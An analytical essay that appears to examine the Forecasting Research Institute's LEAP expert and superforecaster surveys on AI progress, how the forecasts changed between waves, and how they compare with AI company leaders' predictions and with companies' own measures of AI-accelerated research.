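The left side is the total variance of the pooled forecasts. The first term on the right is the average variance within scenarios, or how much growth could vary even if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the variance between scenarios, which depends on how much average growth differs from one scenario to another. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each economist's percentiles. They combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario because respondents gave percentiles only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast.

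A hand calculation roughly reproduces the numbers for 2030. The pooled forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.49 points, so the total variance is about 2.2. Average growth is about one point higher after rapid progress than otherwise, and economists give rapid progress a 14% chance. The variance between scenarios is therefore about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, or 5% of the total, and the other 95% is within scenarios.

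Karger and colleagues then divided both terms into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty that individual economists express about their own forecasts. Disagreement about growth in the same scenario accounts for 16.1%, and the effect of different views of AI progress on growth forecasts accounts for 0.3%. The result for 2050 is similar, at 19.4% and 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI.

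The 0.3% is small because economists expect rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth. The contribution from their differing probabilities of rapid progress equals the squared gap in growth between the scenarios multiplied by the variance of those probabilities. The probabilities typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, so the contribution is 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064, or 0.3% of 2.2. Disagreement within scenarios contributes about 0.36. Even if 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain it would not happen, the contribution from their views of AI would be only 0.12. If they instead all expected rapid progress to bring 18% growth, their current probabilities would contribute about 1.5, over four times as much as disagreement within scenarios.

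Both conclusions can therefore be right about the people they describe. Most of the surveyed economists think rapid progress would add roughly a percentage point to growth, so they can disagree widely about AI and still forecast similar growth. Cunningham compared estimates based on very different assumptions about AI. Some of those estimates are also model results that don't reflect what their authors expect. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model, has written that he does not predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

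The survey also shows that GDP figures will reveal little about which scenario came true. Suppose an observer thinks rapid progress is 14% likely and accepts the economists' pooled forecasts. If she then learns only that growth averaged 3.4% from 2025 to 2029, the middle of the rapid forecast, her probability of rapid progress should fall only to about 13%. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are so widely spread that a result near their centre is no more likely under rapid progress than under slower progress.

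### A participant's objections

The superforecaster who writes the Bayesian Investor blog gave rapid AI progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% interval of 11% to 85%. The same forecaster thinks many of the survey's forecasts will turn out to be about ten times too cautious.

The industry group is a poor guide to what AI companies' staff believe, because its response rate was little over 1%. FRI had a list of 2,209 AI industry professionals before it removed duplicates, and 30 of them took part. The survey took eight hours, and employees who saw the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to leave their work for that long. The length may equally have put off people with little interest in AI.

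The blogger also thinks respondents stayed too close to past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, since the survey's interface displayed historical data prominently. This anchoring would matter most in the rapid scenario, which has no historical precedent.

The most important objection is that the speed of AI's adoption depends on its abilities. Economists expect delays because existing companies change slowly, but sufficiently capable AI could run new companies, which would have no old routines to replace and no staff to persuade or hire. The blogger adds that AI able to do human work would act like rapid population growth, which raises GDP. The objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2050 that assume delays like those seen with electricity. It is less convincing for 2030, and the blogger's own median date for obvious effects on the whole economy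 is early 2030.

The blogger's 32% is much harder to defend. Growth at that rate for 20 years would make the economy about 260 times larger, and even the low end of 11% would make it eight times larger. The blogger argues that the main limit would be how fast robots can be built, and that manufacturing can grow by more than 20% a year. Individual industries have grown that fast, but a whole economy also needs land, energy and raw materials, and voters may object to how quickly their use grows.

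### What would settle the dispute

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, which weakens the decomposition for 2050. An economist who expects AI to stall in 2031 and one who expects it to replace most human labour by 2040 could both be answering about the same rapid scenario. They would disagree about AI progress, but the method would count this as disagreement about AI's economic effects. Bayesian Investor, for example, expected AI and robots to replace most human work in the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario would hardly affect such a forecaster's expectations for 2050.

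Respondents may also have pictured a milder version of the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They take this consistency as a sign that respondents understood the scenarios in broadly the same way. But AI would need robots that outperform people in any home or factory to transform construction and care, so respondents who left them out would have much less reason to expect very high growth. Similarly, Cunningham (2026) writes in *Taking AGI Literally* that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would follow if computers could do everything people can do. He now thinks the effects would be extreme.

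The method also reduces the weight of extreme views. Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% when they pool the forecasts, although some experts expected far more. They also drop respondents whose answers can't be combined consistently, which can happen when someone gives rapid progress a high probability but forecasts a narrow unconditional range for growth. Both steps are reasonable for summarizing typical opinion, but they probably remove some of the people who expect the most from AI.

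A better test would specify AI's abilities more precisely and at a later date. FRI could ask respondents to forecast growth from 2040 to 2050, assuming that by 2040 AI and robots can do every job, including physical ones, as well and as cheaply as people. It could separately ask how likely that scenario is. Cunningham would be right if the growth forecasts moved close together while the probabilities stayed far apart. If economists' growth forecasts for the same fully automated economy still ranged from 4% to 30%, the dispute would be about economics.

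## How the forecasts moved between waves

FRI has asked almost every LEAP question only once. It writes new questions for each wave, so if the panel's answers look bolder in spring than in autumn, the questions may be what changed. To measure a change of mind, FRI has to ask the same people the same question twice. The panel saw the three scenarios for 2030 in both Wave 1 and February 2026, but FRI seems to have changed the wording from a forecast of votes to a probability, and it published a mean for the first survey and medians for the later one. The first true repeat was in Wave 8, in April and May 2026.

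### A scale for the importance of technologies

The repeated question was how much AI will matter to society by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is for technologies of an epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Each respondent divided 100% among the levels.

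To compare two sets of answers, FRI uses each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person gives them. Someone who gives 10% to level 6, 25% to level 7, 35% to level 8, 20% to level 9 and 10% to level 10 has an expected level of 0.6 + 1.75 + 2.8 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 7.95. Moving 20 points from level 7 to level 8 would raise it by 0.2, as would moving 10 points from level 7 to level 9.

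Levels 7, 8 and 9 stand for technologies that come along once a decade, once a century and once a millennium, so each level is about ten times as rare as the one before. Taken literally, an expected level of 7.5 means a technology that comes along about every 32 years, since 10^1.5 is about 32. Averaging the levels plays down extreme outcomes. Someone who thinks levels 7 and 9 are equally likely gets an expected level of 8, the same as someone certain of level 8, although the average of 10 years and 1,000 years is 505 years.

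The scale measures how much a technology matters, whether its effects are good or bad. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public forecast a somewhat or very positive effect. Superforecasters rated AI a little less important than experts did but were more likely to think it would do good.

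### The people who answered twice

In all, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. The table gives their average expected levels and the figures FRI reports for the public. The last column converts the levels into years as above.

| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change | A technology that comes along every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 72 years, then 115 |
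| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 32 years, then 78 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 15 years, then 18 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Meanwhile the public fell further behind both.

FRI's summary gives no margins of error, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level if individual changes follow a bell curve. LEAP began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 participants must have been experts. With those group sizes, the margin on the average change is about ±0.12 for experts and ±0.23 for superforecasters, though weighting the answers would widen both somewhat. Both rises are larger than their margins, so neither looks like a chance result. It is less certain that superforecasters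 moved further than experts, because the difference between the two changes is 0.19, with a margin of about ±0.26.

Another 15% of participants (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. If each of those 69 had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. The large moves nearly cancelled out. If they averaged 1.5 levels in both directions, they added only 0.06 to the overall average, which rose by about 0.24, and smaller revisions added the rest.

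A quarter of the participants still moved by more than a level in nine months, which is striking because one level separates credit cards from electricity. Part of this is probably noise. People who divide 100% among several levels, and who no longer remember what they wrote the previous summer, won't reproduce their answers exactly even if their opinions haven't changed. The average of a few hundred people is much steadier than any one person's answer, so it would be a mistake to read much into one prominent panelist's change of mind.

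The levels that respondents considered most likely changed more visibly. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who gave level 8 their highest probability grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common top choice was level 7 in Wave 1, with 38% of them, and level 8 in Wave 8, with 43%. These figures can exaggerate a change, because a tiny revision can alter which level a person considers most likely. For example, someone who moved from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to the reverse would newly favour level 8, but their expected level would rise by only 0.02. Some of the experts who newly favoured level 8 may also have moved down from level 9.

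### The same people and the whole panel

Change looks smaller among all the experts who answered each wave. Murphy and colleagues report that in Wave 1 experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9, while the public gave 22%. In Wave 8 the average expert gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That makes 35% for level 9 or higher, three points more than in Wave 1, and 70% for level 8 or higher. The average superforecaster gave almost the same chances to the three levels: 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

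The expected level can rise by 0.20 while the chance of reaching level 9 rises by only three points, because the expected level also counts changes lower down. It equals the sum of the chances of reaching each level from 1 to 10. For the person in the example above, the chances are 100% for each of levels 1 to 6, then 90%, 65%, 30% and 10%, and 6 + 0.9 + 0.65 + 0.3 + 0.1 is again 7.95. A three-point gain in the chance of reaching level 9 therefore adds 0.03. The chance of reaching level 10 was 11% in Wave 8, so its rise could have added at most 0.11. If the 264 people resembled the whole panel, at least 0.06 of the 0.20 came from experts who became surer that AI would reach level 7 or 8. The amount is probably a good deal larger, because the chance of reaching level 10 was presumably above zero to begin with.

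Many experts may therefore have changed their forecasts because they dropped the idea that AI will be a minor technology. That is a less dramatic change than a growing belief in upheaval on the scale of agriculture, and an average level can't distinguish between these two changes.

The whole panel's figures can also change because not everyone answers every wave. Suppose 200 experts with an average of 7.86 answer both waves, and another 80 with an average of 7.5 answer only the first. The panel's average rises from 7.76 to 7.86, although nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers who are more sceptical than the people they replace would lower the average and could hide a real rise.

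Comparing the same people removes this problem, but the 264 who were still willing to answer questions about AI after nine months may differ from those who left. If people who thought the subject overblown lost interest and left, and would have kept their old forecasts, the shift among the original panel would be smaller than 0.20. FRI could partly check this by comparing the Wave 1 answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left. If the two groups began at the same level, attrition would be less of a worry.

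### What could have moved them

A forecaster should change her forecast only when something surprises her. Fast AI progress between the summer of 2025 and the following spring would therefore justify a higher forecast only if it was faster than she had expected.

Progress on long tasks was faster than the earlier trend. METR's 50% time horizon rose from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, almost three doublings in nine months. The earlier pace of about seven months per doubling would have produced one and a third. The result would have surprised even a forecaster who had extended that trend, although most panelists presumably answered Wave 8 before it appeared. Epoch AI's index rose steadily, so someone who followed it would have had much less reason to change their forecasts.

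The panelists may also have influenced one another. FRI published the first three waves on 10 November 2025 and reported that where experts and superforecasters disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. Superforecasters who read this could sensibly have moved part of the way towards the experts, which might explain why the gap halved. If so, the rise in superforecasters' forecasts is weak independent support for the rise in experts' forecasts, because it partly reflects the experts' own opinions.

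Taking part in repeated surveys is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes, because the public also answered LEAP's surveys and its forecasts hardly moved. It could still have contributed, since people who answer questions about AI every month read FRI's background texts and probably notice more AI news.

The public reacted more strongly than its 0.07 change suggests. If we simplify by assuming everyone believes AI will turn out to be either a level 7 or a level 9 technology, the experts' 7.86 implies a 43% chance of level 9, and their 8.06 implies 53%. Their odds on level 9 therefore rose from 0.75 to 1.13, a factor of 1.5. Under Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence, they reacted as if the news of those nine months was 1.5 times as likely in a level 9 world as in a level 7 world.

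| Group | Chance of level 9, Wave 1 | Chance of level 9, Wave 8 | Implied strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 43% | 53% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 44.5% | 2.4 |
| Public | 9% | 12.5% | 1.4 |

On this reading, the public responded to the evidence about as strongly as the experts did, though it started much lower. Real forecasts take more than two levels, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

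A factor of 1.5 is weak evidence, and it is arguably right to give the news that little weight. The question is about AI's impact in 2040, more than 14 years after Wave 1, and that impact also depends on how companies, regulators and households respond. METR's tasks cover only software. An expert might have been surprised by every model released that winter and still expect AI to matter about as much as electricity.

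The superforecasters' factor of 2.4 seems closer to what the evidence justified than the experts' 1.5, even if some of the superforecasters' movement was imitation. If task lengths had kept growing at the old pace, nearly three doublings in nine months would have been very unlikely, whereas such surprises would be common in a world where AI becomes a technology of the millennium. Within months, AI had also passed or nearly reached some of the panel's benchmark forecasts.

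### After Wave 8

Neither of the next two waves repeated an earlier question among its main results, but one question in Wave 10 is similar to one from February 2026. In February, the median LEAP expert expected the US economy to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. In June and July, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about advanced economies as a group, and the median expert again forecast 5% growth in 2050 if progress was rapid. Those economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

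The match suggests that five months of new models did little to change what experts think rapid progress would do to growth. The comparison is loose because the countries differ and the two questions may cover different periods. Conditional forecasts are also less likely to move than unconditional ones, because news that makes rapid progress more likely should raise an expert's unconditional growth forecast but need not change her forecast of growth if progress is rapid.

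In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because the models were already on the market, but it showed that a government was willing to intervene at short notice. Respondents would probably have given earlier dates if they had answered a week later, but the question would have to be repeated to measure the change.

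Wave 10 closed on 7 July, so the answers in Waves 9 and 10 predate the mathematical results that AI companies have announced since September. Among other forecasters, professional economists had raised their productivity forecasts before Wave 8, and BloombergNEF has raised its forecast for American data centres since December 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading language models, rather than a human panel, forecast the chance of catastrophes. FRI argues that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. The dashboard can track changes almost as they happen, while a human wave takes about three weeks to collect.

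These forecasts will be hard to compare over time. FRI will have to decide whether to add new models as developers release them, and a new model may answer differently from an old one even if the news is the same. FRI could separate the effect of changing models from the effect of news by running the old and new models together for a while, as it did with people. Accuracy on questions that settle within months also may not carry over to events that have never happened. The dashboard won't show whether human experts have changed their minds. To find that out, FRI needs to repeat the questions it has already asked them.

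### The record since 2022

LEAP is too recent for a proper test of its accuracy, but an earlier FRI project allows one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists, forecast long-term threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. They also answered shorter-term questions, and in 2025 FRI scored the forecasts on the 38 that had been settled by the middle of that year.

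Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. In its account of Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute names three tests on which models improved faster than participants had expected: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

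The participants overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply timid about technology. Assuming that technology always moves faster than forecasters expect would have made those forecasts worse. Any correction has to be specific to AI, and perhaps to benchmarks, since a computer can mark the tournament's three tests and most of the questions LEAP's panel later got wrong. Superforecasters and specialists had equal scores, so neither group's forecasts deserve extra weight when they disagree, and it is reasonable to take the middle of their two answers on the Richter question.

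AI has already reached several of the benchmark scores that LEAP's panel expected only by 2030. This looks like the same mistake again, but early results can only reveal underestimates. The best score on a test never falls, so a forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030 is over. The errors found so far would therefore all be underestimates even if the panel's errors were evenly balanced overall.

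The early misses are still some evidence that the forecasts were too low. A well-judged median for 2030 has an even chance of being passed by 2030 and a much smaller chance of being passed in the first year. Bad luck is unlikely to explain such misses on several tests, although the tests are not independent, because one better model can raise all the scores.

Forecasts for fixed, near-term dates give a fairer check, and the panel's record on them is mixed. AI performance on hard programming problems passed the median expert's 2026 forecast within weeks, but the forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 continued the recent trend and was much closer.

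The experts expected that trend to slow sharply in later years, although METR's results showed no sign of a slowdown. Participants in 2022 had also expected less progress than AI went on to make. The panel therefore seems to have partly corrected its near-term forecasts by following the trend, but to have corrected its longer-term forecasts much less. The upward revision on the Richter scale may be the start of a longer-term correction, but nobody can score that question before 2040, and even then the answer will depend on how people rate AI against electricity and agriculture.

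## What AI company leaders say and what the panels say

LEAP's panelists raised their forecasts between 2025 and 2026, but they still expect far less from AI than the leaders of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues list this gap among their five main findings. They report that the leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expects "much slower progress". They acknowledge that they cannot directly compare the leaders' claims with LEAP's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute left out this caution in its launch post and wrote that the two sets of predictions "diverge sharply".

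The mismatch comes from how the leaders make predictions. In interviews and online posts, they seldom define words such as "intelligence" and rarely give a probability. The questions given to LEAP panelists include a definition, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome.

### The claims

Most of the 2025 claims are about AI matching human abilities in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In March, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. In May, Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

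Elon Musk, who leads xAI and Tesla, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028. In August 2025 he agreed with a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he expected AGI in "the next five to 10 years", or 2030 to 2035, possibly at the lower end. That is later than the 2026 to 2029 range that Murphy and colleagues give for the leaders, although he is one of the four they quote.

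Some claims have no date. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called superintelligence "in sight", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and no outcome could prove him wrong.

The claims of 2026 are narrower, and most concern AI that does AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building AI that works at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI that does more advanced research by March 2028. The Information attributes the dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* attributes them to Altman. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline and made strong progress towards the second.

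In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave AI about a 30% chance of building its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. A month later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, he and Marina Favaro set out the company's evidence and projected that in 2027, if recent trends held, AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

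| Claim | Nearest panel forecast | How far the two can be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | The average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario for the end of 2030 | Partly. The abilities are similar, but the panel's date is three years later and its figure is a share of votes |
| Anthropic: Nobel-level ability in most disciplines by 2027 | 10% chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Weakly. The question covers one discipline, and the prize rules delay the answer |
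| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | Economists: 6% in 2050 after rapid progress | Well on the measure, poorly on the date |
| Altman: AGI probably by January 2029 | 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100 | Partly. Altman gave no definition, and FRI's requires a product on sale at a limited price |
| Altman: ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon" | Even odds of three companies with five or fewer employees, each worth $10 billion, by the end of 2032 | Weakly. FRI's threshold is 20 times higher per employee |
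| Musk: no jobs left for people by 2030 | 2% more jobs in six white-collar occupations by the start of 2031 | Well. Both cannot be right |
| Hassabis: an effect ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution | 11% chance of level 10 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 | Loosely. He gave no date and no measure of size |
| Clark: 60% chance that AI builds its successor alone by the end of 2028 | 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 (pilot experts) | Partly. The deadlines match, but one event is an ability and the other a speed |
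| Anthropic: week-long tasks in 2027 | 8-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030 | Well. Both use METR's time horizon, though Anthropic's figure is for 50% success |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None that asks about the ability itself | Hardly. OpenAI states a target and gives no probability |

### How large the gap is

The claim about week-long tasks can be compared most directly with the panels' forecasts. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months, and that the trend looks the same at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026, so at that pace AI would reach eight hours five and a half months later, in autumn 2026. The median expert expected this in 2030. The two sides agree on the measure and the starting point, and disagree only about whether the doubling will continue.

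Clark and the pilot's experts may disagree less than it seems. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% if a panel agreed by 2027 that AI could replace human researchers. Combining that with Clark's 30% for 2027 gives at least a 15% chance of a threefold acceleration. The experts' overall forecast is 20%, and the small difference could come from other ways the acceleration might happen. Clark disagrees mostly with the superforecasters, whose forecast is 8%.

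The gap between Amodei's unemployment forecast and the economists' depends partly on who counts as unemployed. The economists in the 2025–26 economic survey expected about 11 million fewer people in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If all 11 million kept looking for work, they would count as unemployed, and the economists' 6% would become about 13%. That is within Amodei's range, but some 20 years later. The forecasts would then differ more on timing than on how many people AI could displace.

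Murphy and colleagues sometimes read the leaders too literally. Their introduction presents leaders as forecasting AI that cures all diseases and greatly speeds up economic growth. Hassabis said that "one day maybe" AI could help to cure all disease. In 2024, Amodei called growth of 20% a year in poorer countries "a dream scenario" and perhaps a goal. Some of the panel's forecasts come near the hope about disease. In Wave 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters thought that rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can eradicate today, and ten more years of life expectancy. Those forecasts are conditional on rapid progress, so they don't show that the panel expects the benefits the leaders describe.

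The comparison also sets the median of a large panel against a few of the industry's boldest forecasters, but forecasts within a panel vary too. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least even odds of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and the superforecaster behind the Bayesian Investor blog gave rapid progress a 49% chance. These people might agree more with Amodei's forecasts than with the median expert's.

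Even so, FRI's conclusion is correct about the direction. No reading of "all jobs" is compatible with 2% more lawyers, architects and programmers. Altman gave AGI better than even odds by January 2029, while a panelist whose answers matched the medians would give it a 20% chance by 2039. The conditions on price and on the panel's agreement could explain a few years of that difference, but hardly all of it.

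### Predictions that have come due

Some panelists explained their slower forecasts by citing the leaders' failed predictions. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would do 90% of coding in the United States within six months "a fantastic dud". Another wrote that autonomous driving had always turned out worse than Musk promised.

Amodei had also predicted that AI could be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, Tech Newsday reported in *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. Anthropic is the most favourable place to test this prediction, since its engineers use their own product. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, two months after the predicted date. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure slightly understates Claude's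 share, because some of the remaining lines are machine-generated files and the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote.

The prediction therefore came close to true at one company, slightly late, but failed for the country as a whole. Even in Y Combinator's winter 2025 group, whose start-ups are probably keener than most on such tools, only a quarter of founders generated up to 95% of their code with AI, according to the accelerator's president. But the panelist who laughed at the forecast missed how much would change at Anthropic. Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change there would have been much further off than Amodei's.

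Musk's deadline of the end of 2025 passed without an AI that could do everything a capable person can. Well into 2026, OpenAI's researchers still had to intervene in much of the work they gave their agents. The deadline for Musk's 2027 or 2028 prediction has not passed, but "the intelligence of all humans" has no agreed measure, so he could claim success based on a few spectacular results.

Anthropic's claim about Nobel-level ability has fared better, at least in mathematics. More than a year before the end of 2027, AI systems had produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem and, working with a mathematician at Anthropic, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Murphy and colleagues, like most of their panel, did not expect this so soon. They called the claim's implications "somewhat unclear" when they compared it with the panel's 20% forecast for 2030. The claim also covers far more than mathematics,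 and testing it in biology has to wait for experiments.

OpenAI met its own deadline for a research intern, but it chose the target and judged the result. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even if no task of that length failed, the agents finished fewer than half of them without help, far below the 80% in LEAP's question about 8-hour tasks. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since researchers can interrupt an agent because they changed their minds. The panel's date of 2030 and OpenAI's announcement can both be right, because an agent can be useful under supervision long before it is reliable.

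### What the companies measure

The companies now publish figures on their own research, a subject that LEAP's questions mostly did not cover. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

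A test that Anthropic repeats with each model is stronger evidence. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain on a real training run is unlikely. The comparisons between models and with a human are sound, but they concern a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

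Anthropic also tested judgement, which is harder to score. It showed models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had led a session with Claude in the wrong direction, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would give the better answer 42% of the time. This is a real advance on earlier models, but the human is still ahead, and the comparison relies on a Claude model as the judge.

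In one case, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them choose their own experiments. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

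Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that in September Anthropic published several measures of the pace of AI development. The most quoted figure is the share of its research that Claude "leads", which the company put at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise that work. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), none of it reached the level that Anthropic calls fully autonomous, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

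The rise in Claude's share of the work from under 1% to 26% in six months is a poor basis for extrapolation, because the share depends on the total amount of work. If the share followed an S-shaped curve, its odds would keep multiplying by a constant factor, here at least 35, and the share would reach about 92% after another six months. But if people carry out 100 projects, as they always did, and Claude leads 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude leads 26% of the work without anyone having handed over anything. Anthropic describes such extra work, including repairs that its staff had put off for years, so some of the 26% probably comes from it.

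By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent work, or one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, three agents may try three versions of the same idea, and a person may throw all of them away.

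OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code made up the largest share in January, and every category had grown by August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power then than in early 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures because tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

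### How much faster research has become

None of these figures measures progress itself. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In November, METR, an outside organization, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to account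 for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and little or none to faster growth in computing power.

METR's 1.9 is consistent with Anthropic's "not yet twice". METR's figure compares the company's current pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic's compares it with what the pace would be now without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI makes research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since AI was already helping a little during the earlier period.

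Some employees gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, a few thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They could be right about their own tasks even if the company's research as a whole sped up much less. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If AI made half of the company's research 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go only 1.8 times faster. Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, because people there cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

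METR's estimate may be too high because it relies on an index of tests that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's index of the best public models has shown no such doubling since 2024. The two can differ because METR saw scores for unreleased models at one company, while Epoch's index follows whichever company leads. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details would show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

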